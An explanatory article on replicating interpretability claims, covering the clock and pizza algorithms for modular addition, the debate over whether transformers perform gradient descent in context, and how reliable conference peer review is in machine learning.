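| 1 and 3 | 60° | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0 and 4 | 60° | 1 | 0.50 |
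| 6 and 10 | 240° | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 and 11 | None, because it is at the centre | 1 | 0 |

The directions 60° and 240° lie on the same line. The pizza algorithm fails on 5 and 11 because they are opposite each other, and the midpoint of every opposite pair is the centre, whatever the pair's sum. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exactly opposite pairs, but some pairs are nearly opposite. A network can compensate by using several frequencies, since numbers nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

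Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only one circle in each network's representation of its inputs. The constant-attention network then answered 32.8 percent of questions correctly and failed at particular values of $a-b$, as the pizza formula predicts. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4 percent, while the standard network reached 100 percent.

They also introduced two measures to classify networks automatically. Gradient symmetry measures whether small changes to the representations of $a$ and $b$ affect a score in the same way. It was 99 percent for the constant-attention network and 33 percent for the standard one. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, relative to its variation among all pairs. A low value means that the score depends mainly on $a-b$, which is typical of the pizza algorithm. It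 was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one.

When Zhong and colleagues gradually mixed learned attention with constant attention, the networks changed sharply from one algorithm to the other. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention before they used the clock algorithm. Some networks fell between the two, possibly because they used a different algorithm on different circles.

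The clock and pizza algorithms describe only some of the networks. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers represented numbers on circles clearly enough to count as circular, and the share was between 6 and 12 percent for transformers with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues left a detailed analysis of the algorithms these networks use for later.

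### A common algorithm at a higher level

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clock and pizza networks use the same overall strategy. They compare it with the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of numbers, and only 10 is in both sets.

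A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors to use in this way. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate sets instead. A neuron with frequency 2 responds to a number $x$ roughly as $\cos(2\pi\cdot 2x/59)$. It responds most to 0, almost as much to 29 and 30, and slightly less to 1 and 58. A neuron with frequency 3 responds most to 0, then to 20 and 39, then to 19 and 40. Only 0 is in both sets, so the two frequencies together can identify it.

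The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that random frequencies are enough to separate the correct answer from all the others if their number is proportional to the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, five frequencies for a modulus of 59 give the correct answer a lead of more than 0.5 with at least 90 percent probability. When they trained clock, pizza and ordinary feed-forward networks with different moduli, the number of frequencies grew approximately with the logarithm of the modulus.

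Replacing neurons in the first layer with fitted waves, each the sum of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$, left many networks perfectly accurate across a wide range of training settings. Later layers of deeper transformers also needed waves in $a+b$.

This account does not contradict Zhong and colleagues, because McCracken and colleagues define an algorithm as a strategy of the whole network and treat clock and pizza as different ways to carry it out. They compare this to exploring a graph by breadth-first search, which is the same algorithm whether a program stores its data in a linked list or a queue.

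A more abstract description is easier to confirm because more networks fit it. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every neuron that responds as a wave satisfies their definition of an approximate set. The description still makes testable predictions, such as the logarithmic growth in frequencies, but it does not predict whether a network will have trouble with opposite numbers, because that depends on the lower-level steps.

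### One geometry or two

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues made a stronger claim in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (December 2025). They argue that transformers with constant attention and those with learned attention implement the same algorithm even at a lower level, so these transformers are not a counterexample to the idea that similar networks learn similar solutions. The team included all five people who wrote the earlier work.

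Their argument starts from the wave model of neurons. Before the ReLU, a neuron in the first feed-forward layer computes approximately

$$\cos(wa+\phi_L)+\cos(wb+\phi_R),$$

where the phases $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ shift the two waves. If the phases are equal in every neuron with a given frequency, these neurons receive information only about the sum of the two positions on the circle. This sum has two coordinates, and its possible values fill a disc, as the midpoints do in the pizza algorithm. If the phases are unrelated, the neurons receive both positions separately. These have four coordinates and form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. In neither case do the neurons receive the single circle of summed angles that the clock algorithm would supply.

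Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded two of the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one described as a clock and the other as a pizza. In both, two directions explained more than 99 percent of the variation in a group of first-layer neurons with the same frequency, and the values formed a disc. Because both teams studied the same networks, different training runs cannot explain their disagreement. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained hundreds of new networks and found that both kinds of transformer usually had nearly equal phases, but networks that received the two numbers' representations side by side, rather than added together, formed a torus.

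This is good evidence that the inputs to the first feed-forward layer look much more alike than the clock and pizza descriptions imply. It is weaker evidence that the algorithms are the same, because the remaining variation of less than 1 percent could matter for pairs of nearly opposite numbers, where the disc carries almost no information about the sum. A useful test would be to remove that variation from a clock network and check whether the network starts to fail on those pairs.

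Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' other results also leave room for a difference between the two kinds of transformer. They recalculated gradient symmetry using every combination of two inputs and an answer, about 205,000 in total, whereas Zhong and colleagues had sampled 100. The values for the two kinds overlapped, and neither gradient symmetry nor distance irrelevance always separated them, but their average gradient symmetry still differed clearly. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues label this difference "very strong" in their tables, although they conclude that the two kinds are very close under all their measures. They also found that some neurons in transformers with learned attention contain a wave in the sum of the inputs, which suggests that attention does some of the multiplication.

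To include the networks that form a torus, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe the disc as a flattened torus and propose that all the networks compute the same map from a torus to a circle. The networks are almost guaranteed to agree at this level. If each number is represented as a point on a circle, a pair of numbers is a point on a torus and their sum is a point on a circle, so any network that represents numbers this way and adds correctly must compute that map.

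Whether clock and pizza networks agree therefore depends on the level of description:

| Level of description | Clock and pizza networks |
|---|---|
| Answers | The same |
| Strategy of combining several frequencies to identify the sum | The same |
| Inputs to the first feed-forward layer, within one frequency | Almost the same |
| Gradient symmetry and dependence of the scores on $a-b$ | Different on average, with some overlap |
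| Particular frequencies | Can differ from run to run |

The accounts of group operations by Chughtai and Stander and their colleagues turned out to be similarly compatible, because each described part of the same computation. Someone replicating an implementation claim should test it at the same level of description as the original claim. Showing that two networks combine frequencies in the same way would not replicate the finding that one of them multiplies coordinates.

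The two papers proposing a common description also do not independently confirm each other, because they share authors and the later one relies on the earlier one's wave model of neurons. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues cite other teams that have found neurons of this form, so the model itself has wider support, but another team needs to test their conclusion that the two algorithms are the same.

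### How to tell the formulas apart

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, tested whether networks trained with different learning rules use the same algorithm. They trained feed-forward networks to add modulo 31 and compared the networks' scores for all possible answers with the clock and pizza formulas.

They first generated artificial scores from each formula. The clock formula's basis, the set of waves from which its scores are built, explained 0.81 of the variance of the pizza scores, and the pizza formula's basis explained the same share of the variance of the clock scores. Explained variance alone could therefore make either algorithm look like a good account of the other.

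The figure follows from the formulas. At one frequency, they differ only by the factor $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$. The average of this factor over all pairs is about $2/\pi$, and the average of its square is about $1/2$. The share of variance that the two formulas have in common is therefore

$$\frac{(2/\pi)^2}{1/2}=\frac{8}{\pi^2}\approx0.81 .$$

For the same reason, the clock formula explained about 75 percent of the variance when Zhong and colleagues kept one circle in their pizza network. The evidence for the pizza algorithm was that its formula explained 99 percent.

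Sager and colleagues found two measures that do distinguish the formulas. The first is the extra variance the fit explains when the pizza basis is added to the clock basis. This gain was 0.19 for artificial pizza scores, which is the share the clock basis leaves unexplained, but at most 0.0012 for their trained networks, about the same as for random noise. The second is distance irrelevance, which was between 0.976 and 0.990 in the main comparison, far above the 0.17 that Zhong and colleagues had reported for a pizza network.

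These results rule out the pizza formula for the networks that Sager and colleagues trained, but they support the clock less decisively. A high distance irrelevance means only that the scores do not follow the pizza pattern. The clock basis explained 57 percent of the variance in networks trained with the usual method and 42 percent in those trained with a modified learning rule. The unexplained part varied considerably between training runs, so Sager and colleagues see little evidence of a second algorithm that all the runs share. For both learning rules, the explained part alone was enough to answer every test question correctly.

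The modified rule rescales the gradients so that every neuron in the first layer receives a learning signal of the same size. Networks trained this way spread the computation over the equivalent of 254 of the layer's 256 neurons, compared with 154 under the usual method. A replication that looked for the same number of active neurons would have failed, even though Sager and colleagues consider the algorithm unchanged.

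This work comes from a separate team and uses a different architecture, modulus and set of learning rules, but it does not settle the dispute over transformers. Its networks receive the two numbers side by side, like the ones in which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a torus. The networks with the torus also had high distance irrelevance and no attention layer to multiply coordinates before the first neurons. Applying the added-variance measure to the published transformers would test the disagreement more directly.

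## Peer review and criticism after publication

Few readers can rerun the measurements that distinguish a clock network from a pizza network, so many rely on whether a conference accepted the paper. Most peer review in machine learning takes place at conferences, where a few researchers read each submission and recommend whether to accept it. The value of their recommendation on an implementation claim depends on what they can check from the manuscript.

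### What reviewers can check

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML, 2023) asked its reviewers in a tutorial to report any claim without good support. Its examples included gaps in a proof, experiments whose design or results don't support a claim, and poor choices of data or hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). In one sample comment, a reviewer points out that an equation holds only for nonnegative numbers and traces the error through a lemma to the paper's main theorem. The tutorial contains nothing about rerunning experiments.

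Reviewers also have little time. ICML (2025) aimed to give each reviewer about five submissions for that year's conference. Reviewers needed research experience equivalent to a second-year graduate student's and at least two peer-reviewed papers as a primary author. Authors could link to code in their replies, but reviewers did not have to follow the links.

The problems that researchers have found in implementation claims differ in how much work it took to find them:

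| Problem | What it took to find it |
|---|---|
| The weights in Proposition 1 depend on the number of examples | Reading the construction |
| Rescaling made unrelated changes look similar in the work of Dai and colleagues | Reading the method and doing a short calculation |
| Untrained networks produce much of the similarity that Dai and colleagues reported | Running a missing baseline |
| Newton's method fits the middle layers of a deep network better than plain gradient descent does | Proposing a rival and comparing it with every layer |
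| Interventions that seemed to support the coset account have similar effects in networks that cannot use cosets | Training 128 other networks |

A reviewer could have asked Dai and colleagues for the untrained baseline in one sentence, but the manuscript gave no way to know the result of that comparison.

Von Oswald and colleagues released notebooks for their main experiments, which used small networks and ten-dimensional inputs, so a reviewer could probably have repeated the single-layer comparison on an ordinary computer. But repeating it would not have shown whether the result extends to language models.

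### From preprint to ICML

The team posted the paper as a preprint in December 2022. In the first abstract, they claimed that "trained Transformers implement gradient descent in their forward pass" and said this made it possible, at least for regression problems, to understand the inner workings of transformers that learn in context. ICML's rules for authors allowed preprints, so a paper could attract a following before any reviewer had assessed it, but they strongly discouraged advertising preprints on social media or in the press during review.

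Von Oswald and colleagues revised the preprint in May 2023. In the new abstract, which also appeared in the ICML proceedings that July, they wrote that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers", meaning that the transformers fit models by gradient descent while processing an input. The team now claimed to understand in-context learning in transformers, which is slightly narrower than understanding the transformers themselves, but they also introduced the term "mesa-optimizer", which readers on the Alignment Forum had disputed. ICML selected the paper for an oral presentation, which most accepted papers do not receive.

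Google's publication page for the paper has a different version of the abstract, in which von Oswald and colleagues claim understanding only for "our simple regression tasks" and do not mention mesa-optimizers. The page is undated, so it is unclear whether this more careful wording came before or after the published abstract.

It is also unclear whether reviewers asked for any of these changes. ICML described publishing reviews of accepted papers as new in 2025, so the reviews of this paper are probably not public. The first author had said on the Alignment Forum that he was already working on a second version.

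### Titles and hypotheses

The title *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* states as fact what the paper calls a hypothesis. In the published text, von Oswald and colleagues use the same words to name their Hypothesis 1, which covers transformers trained on any task of predicting the next item in a sequence. Just before it, they say they expect their findings on linear self-attention to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

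A figure caption in the same paper also overstates the results, which a reviewer could have noticed without running any experiments. The caption presents them as confirming a match between $K$ steps of gradient descent and trained transformers with $K$ linear layers. This is true for one layer, but the team's own two-layer networks did better than two steps of gradient descent, which is why they introduced GD++.

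Other titles in the field have similar problems. Ahn and colleagues titled their paper *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, although their abstract specifies linear transformers. Dai and colleagues state in their subtitle that language models implicitly perform gradient descent. Critics overstate their results too. Hill and colleagues titled their paper *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, but their main evidence came from inputs in directions absent from the training data.

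A modest title does not seem to prevent recognition. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) selected "What learning algorithm is in-context learning? Investigations with linear models", by Akyürek and colleagues, for an oral presentation and labelled it a top 5 percent paper.

### Criticism on the Alignment Forum

The earliest public criticism of the paper by von Oswald's team came from readers of the preprint. A post on the Alignment Forum summarised it favourably but objected that the team had only really examined the mechanism in single-layer, attention-only transformers. Von Oswald acknowledged the restriction to attention-only transformers and said he was planning language experiments and looking for a way to test the hypothesis in pretrained models. The published abstract still reports experiments only on regression, along with a discussion of parallels to induction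 heads.

The dispute over mesa-optimizers led to a correction in the same thread. The post's author first defended the term by citing Hubinger and colleagues' definition. After nostalgebraist replied that nobody could redirect the network to another loss, the author agreed that being redirectable was a reasonable requirement and linked to the objection from the post. The author then asked whether a network that could switch between three losses would qualify, and how much of a circuit someone could change before it became a new circuit. Peer review rarely produces a public exchange this quickly, but people who read only the published paper will not see it.

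A longer essay on the forum shows why such criticism also needs checking. Its author expected from the abstract that the paper would explain how GPT models use examples, and rightly complained that the experiments did not address this. The author also questioned the free parameters in GD++ and argued that Dai and colleagues had listed similarities that they had built into their comparison. The author did not test the claims about language models with measurements, but Shen, Deutch and their colleagues later did.

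The essay makes at least two technical mistakes. It treats linear self-attention as equivalent to one matrix multiplication, and concludes that such a layer could almost be expected to represent a gradient step. The layer's answer is linear in the query when the examples are fixed, but the layer also multiplies the query by the example inputs and targets, which a single multiplication by a fixed matrix cannot do.

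The author's second mistake is to find it curious that GD++ describes two-layer networks but not one-layer networks. GD++ changes the inputs that the next layer uses, so in a one-layer network this change cannot affect the answer. A reviewer who had worked through the construction could have corrected both mistakes.

### Checks after acceptance

Several of the most informative tests of the gradient-descent claim came after ICML's decision. The theorems about a single layer strengthened the narrow claim. The layer-by-layer comparison by Fu and colleagues then weakened the case for plain gradient descent in deeper networks, and tests by Deutch, Shen and their colleagues weakened the case for implicit fine-tuning in language models.

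A post in ICLR Blogposts (2024), a conference track for posts about published research, replicates the one-layer experiment with new linear layers trained on prompts of different lengths. The layers' predictions and sensitivities converged to those of a gradient step at every length, and faster on longer prompts. The post uses the same measures as the original paper, so the replication mainly guards against an unusual training run or an error in the original code. It also notes that a complete empirical proof would have to compare the outputs on every possible input.

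They also derived a formula for the best learning rate for the gradient step that is compared with the network. The original team had chosen this rate by search. For ten examples in ten dimensions, with each entry drawn uniformly between $-1$ and 1, the expected error is lowest at a rate of about 1.5, where it is about half the error from always answering zero. A match between the trained layer and the gradient step is better evidence when the rate is calculated in advance than when it is chosen by searching for the lowest loss.

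### How consistently conferences judge papers

In 2014 and 2021, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23 percent of these papers in 2021 and that, as in 2014, about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the process had run again. In its summary, NeurIPS (2021) reported that the other committee rejected 50.6 percent of accepted papers. In 2021, a rejected paper had a 14.9 percent chance of acceptance on a second review, compared with 17.5 percent in 2014.

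These figures imply that each committee accepted about 23 percent of the papers. If both had chosen papers at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 35 percent of papers, and each would have rejected 77 percent of those the other accepted. The committees agreed considerably more often than that, but a paper accepted by one still had only about an even chance of being accepted by the other.

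NeurIPS asked the senior reviewers about the 203 papers that only one committee had recommended. They commented on 99 papers, but both committees responded for only 18, which limits what the survey can show. In some cases, one committee had found what it considered a fatal flaw. Review can catch serious errors, but this may depend on who reads the paper.

*Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2024) estimates that review scores were about half objective, meaning shared by different reviewers, and half subjective. The shared part can still be wrong, because reviewers could all find the same elegant but false account convincing.

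The 2021 analysis also suggests that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions, so selection for an oral presentation probably adds less evidence than its prestige implies. The experiments also measure whether two committees agree, not whether their decisions are correct. Two careful committees could both accept an intervention study when neither had the means to test its claim against a rival explanation.

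Conferences have since changed some of their review procedures. NeurIPS planned to make its 2023 reviews and discussions with authors public while keeping reviewers anonymous. Ahn and colleagues presented their paper there that year, so readers should be able to see which of its assumptions the reviewers questioned. ICML let reviewers use language models for copy-editing in 2023 but banned generative AI tools from reviewing in 2025.

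ICML's 2025 rules also required most submissions to name an author who would review other papers, a practice called reciprocal reviewing. ICML (2026) kept this practice, which increases the number of reviewers but may bring in some who would rather not review. The duplicate-review results are too old to show whether any of these changes made decisions more consistent.

### Research that laboratories publish themselves

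Some influential interpretability research never goes through conference peer review. Anthropic published its 2022 study of induction heads on its own website, and researchers at Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing in forum posts. Peer-reviewed papers then build on this work. For example, von Oswald and colleagues discuss how gradient descent might explain induction heads. Their reviewers could judge that argument but were not reviewing the original study.

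Lan and colleagues write that studies from leading experts benefit from rigorous internal verification. This may be true, but both of their examples are conference papers, so they are not evidence about work that is never peer reviewed. Internal checks may be more thorough than a reviewer's, since colleagues can rerun the code and examine the model. But outsiders cannot tell how hard those colleagues looked for errors, or what they would have done with an unwelcome result.

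For checking a paper's results, access to the model usually matters more than where the paper was published. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat an intervention on GPT-2 or Llama-3.1-8B, because their weights are public. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so outsiders need its cooperation to repeat experiments on Claude's activations. Conference reviewers of a paper on Claude could check its reasoning, controls and wording, but they would still have to trust the measurements.

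### A proposal for continuous review

Lan and colleagues propose a platform where review continues after publication. Researchers could post results too small for a paper, such as a failed replication or an extra baseline, along with their code. Others could comment on these results, extend them, and turn recurring lessons into guidelines that remain open to revision.

The platform would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, and warn anyone following the claim if one of them failed. For example, the claim that GPT models learn by implicit fine-tuning would link to the similarity scores reported by Dai and colleagues. The results from untrained networks would then prompt readers to reconsider the claim.

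One of the proposal's examples is an imagined audit of a study about a medical model. According to the study, certain components recognise signs of a heart attack in a patient's description. The auditors replicate part of the experiment with new random seeds and similar prompts, but then notice that the study measured only the probability of the answer "urgent".

This measure can mislead. If a patch raised the probability of "urgent" from 10 to 20 percent and that of "not urgent" from 10 to 40 percent, at the expense of other words, it would count as a success in the study, even though the wrong answer would now be twice as likely as the right one. Repeating the experiment with the same measure would not expose the problem.

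Lan and colleagues also give examples of useful checks that are hard to find. In a LessWrong comment, a researcher applied causal scrubbing to the proposed circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2. The circuit recovered only a fraction of the original effect, much less than expected from the first paper's measure, but the researcher was unsure how to interpret the numbers. In a separate discussion about applying an interpretability method to untrained networks, a participant pointed out that researchers had already run the experiment at least three times. A searchable record could have made those attempts easier to find.

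The platform does not yet have users, and attracting them may be the hardest part. Checking someone else's result takes time and brings less prestige than publishing a new one. Lan and colleagues hope that public portfolios of reviews and replications will help researchers' careers, but the portfolios would help only if employers valued them. The platform would also have to filter out spam and decide who counts as an expert. One suggestion is to have a language model assess whether votes are well argued, though someone would have to check its assessments.

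Scoring claims automatically would be difficult too. Lan and colleagues suggest that software could estimate a claim's credibility from the evidence linked to it, with people making the final judgement. The software would need to detect when several tests share a flaw, or it would count one mistake as several independent confirmations. Researchers also need to agree on terms, because Lan and colleagues use "replication" for an exact repeat and "reproduction" for a test under new conditions, while many others use the words the other way round.

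Some of the work is already under way elsewhere:

- Second Look Research aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety studies.
- ReproducedPapers.org collects reproductions of machine learning papers.
- ARBOR lets researchers post questions and partial results about reasoning models and find collaborators.

These projects make checks easier to find or organise, but someone still has to choose a claim and check it. Lan and colleagues use the dispute over group operations to argue for their platform, because ICML had accepted both of the papers that seemed to contradict each other. A platform might have revealed the conflict sooner, but Wu and colleagues had to work out the missing part of the computation and test it on 100 networks to resolve it, far more work than most comments involve.

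### How much weight acceptance deserves

Acceptance is some evidence for an implementation claim, but usually much weaker evidence than passing a good independent test. Suppose, using invented rates, that half of submitted claims are true and that a conference accepts 30 percent of the true ones and 16 percent of the false ones. It then accepts 23 percent overall, about the same as NeurIPS in 2021. Acceptance raises the probability that a claim is true from 50 to 65 percent, while rejection lowers it only to 45 percent. If 90 percent of true claims and 18 percent of false ones pass an independent test, passing it raises the probability from 50 to 83 percent.

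Acceptance at a conference deserves more weight when reviewers can check the claim by reading, such as a proof that certain weights perform a gradient step, provided they worked through it. It deserves much less weight when the claim depends on interventions that nobody outside the team has repeated, or when the paper's title covers models the team did not test. For these claims, a reader will usually learn more from the controls, the released code and any later attempts to refute the result than from the name of the conference.
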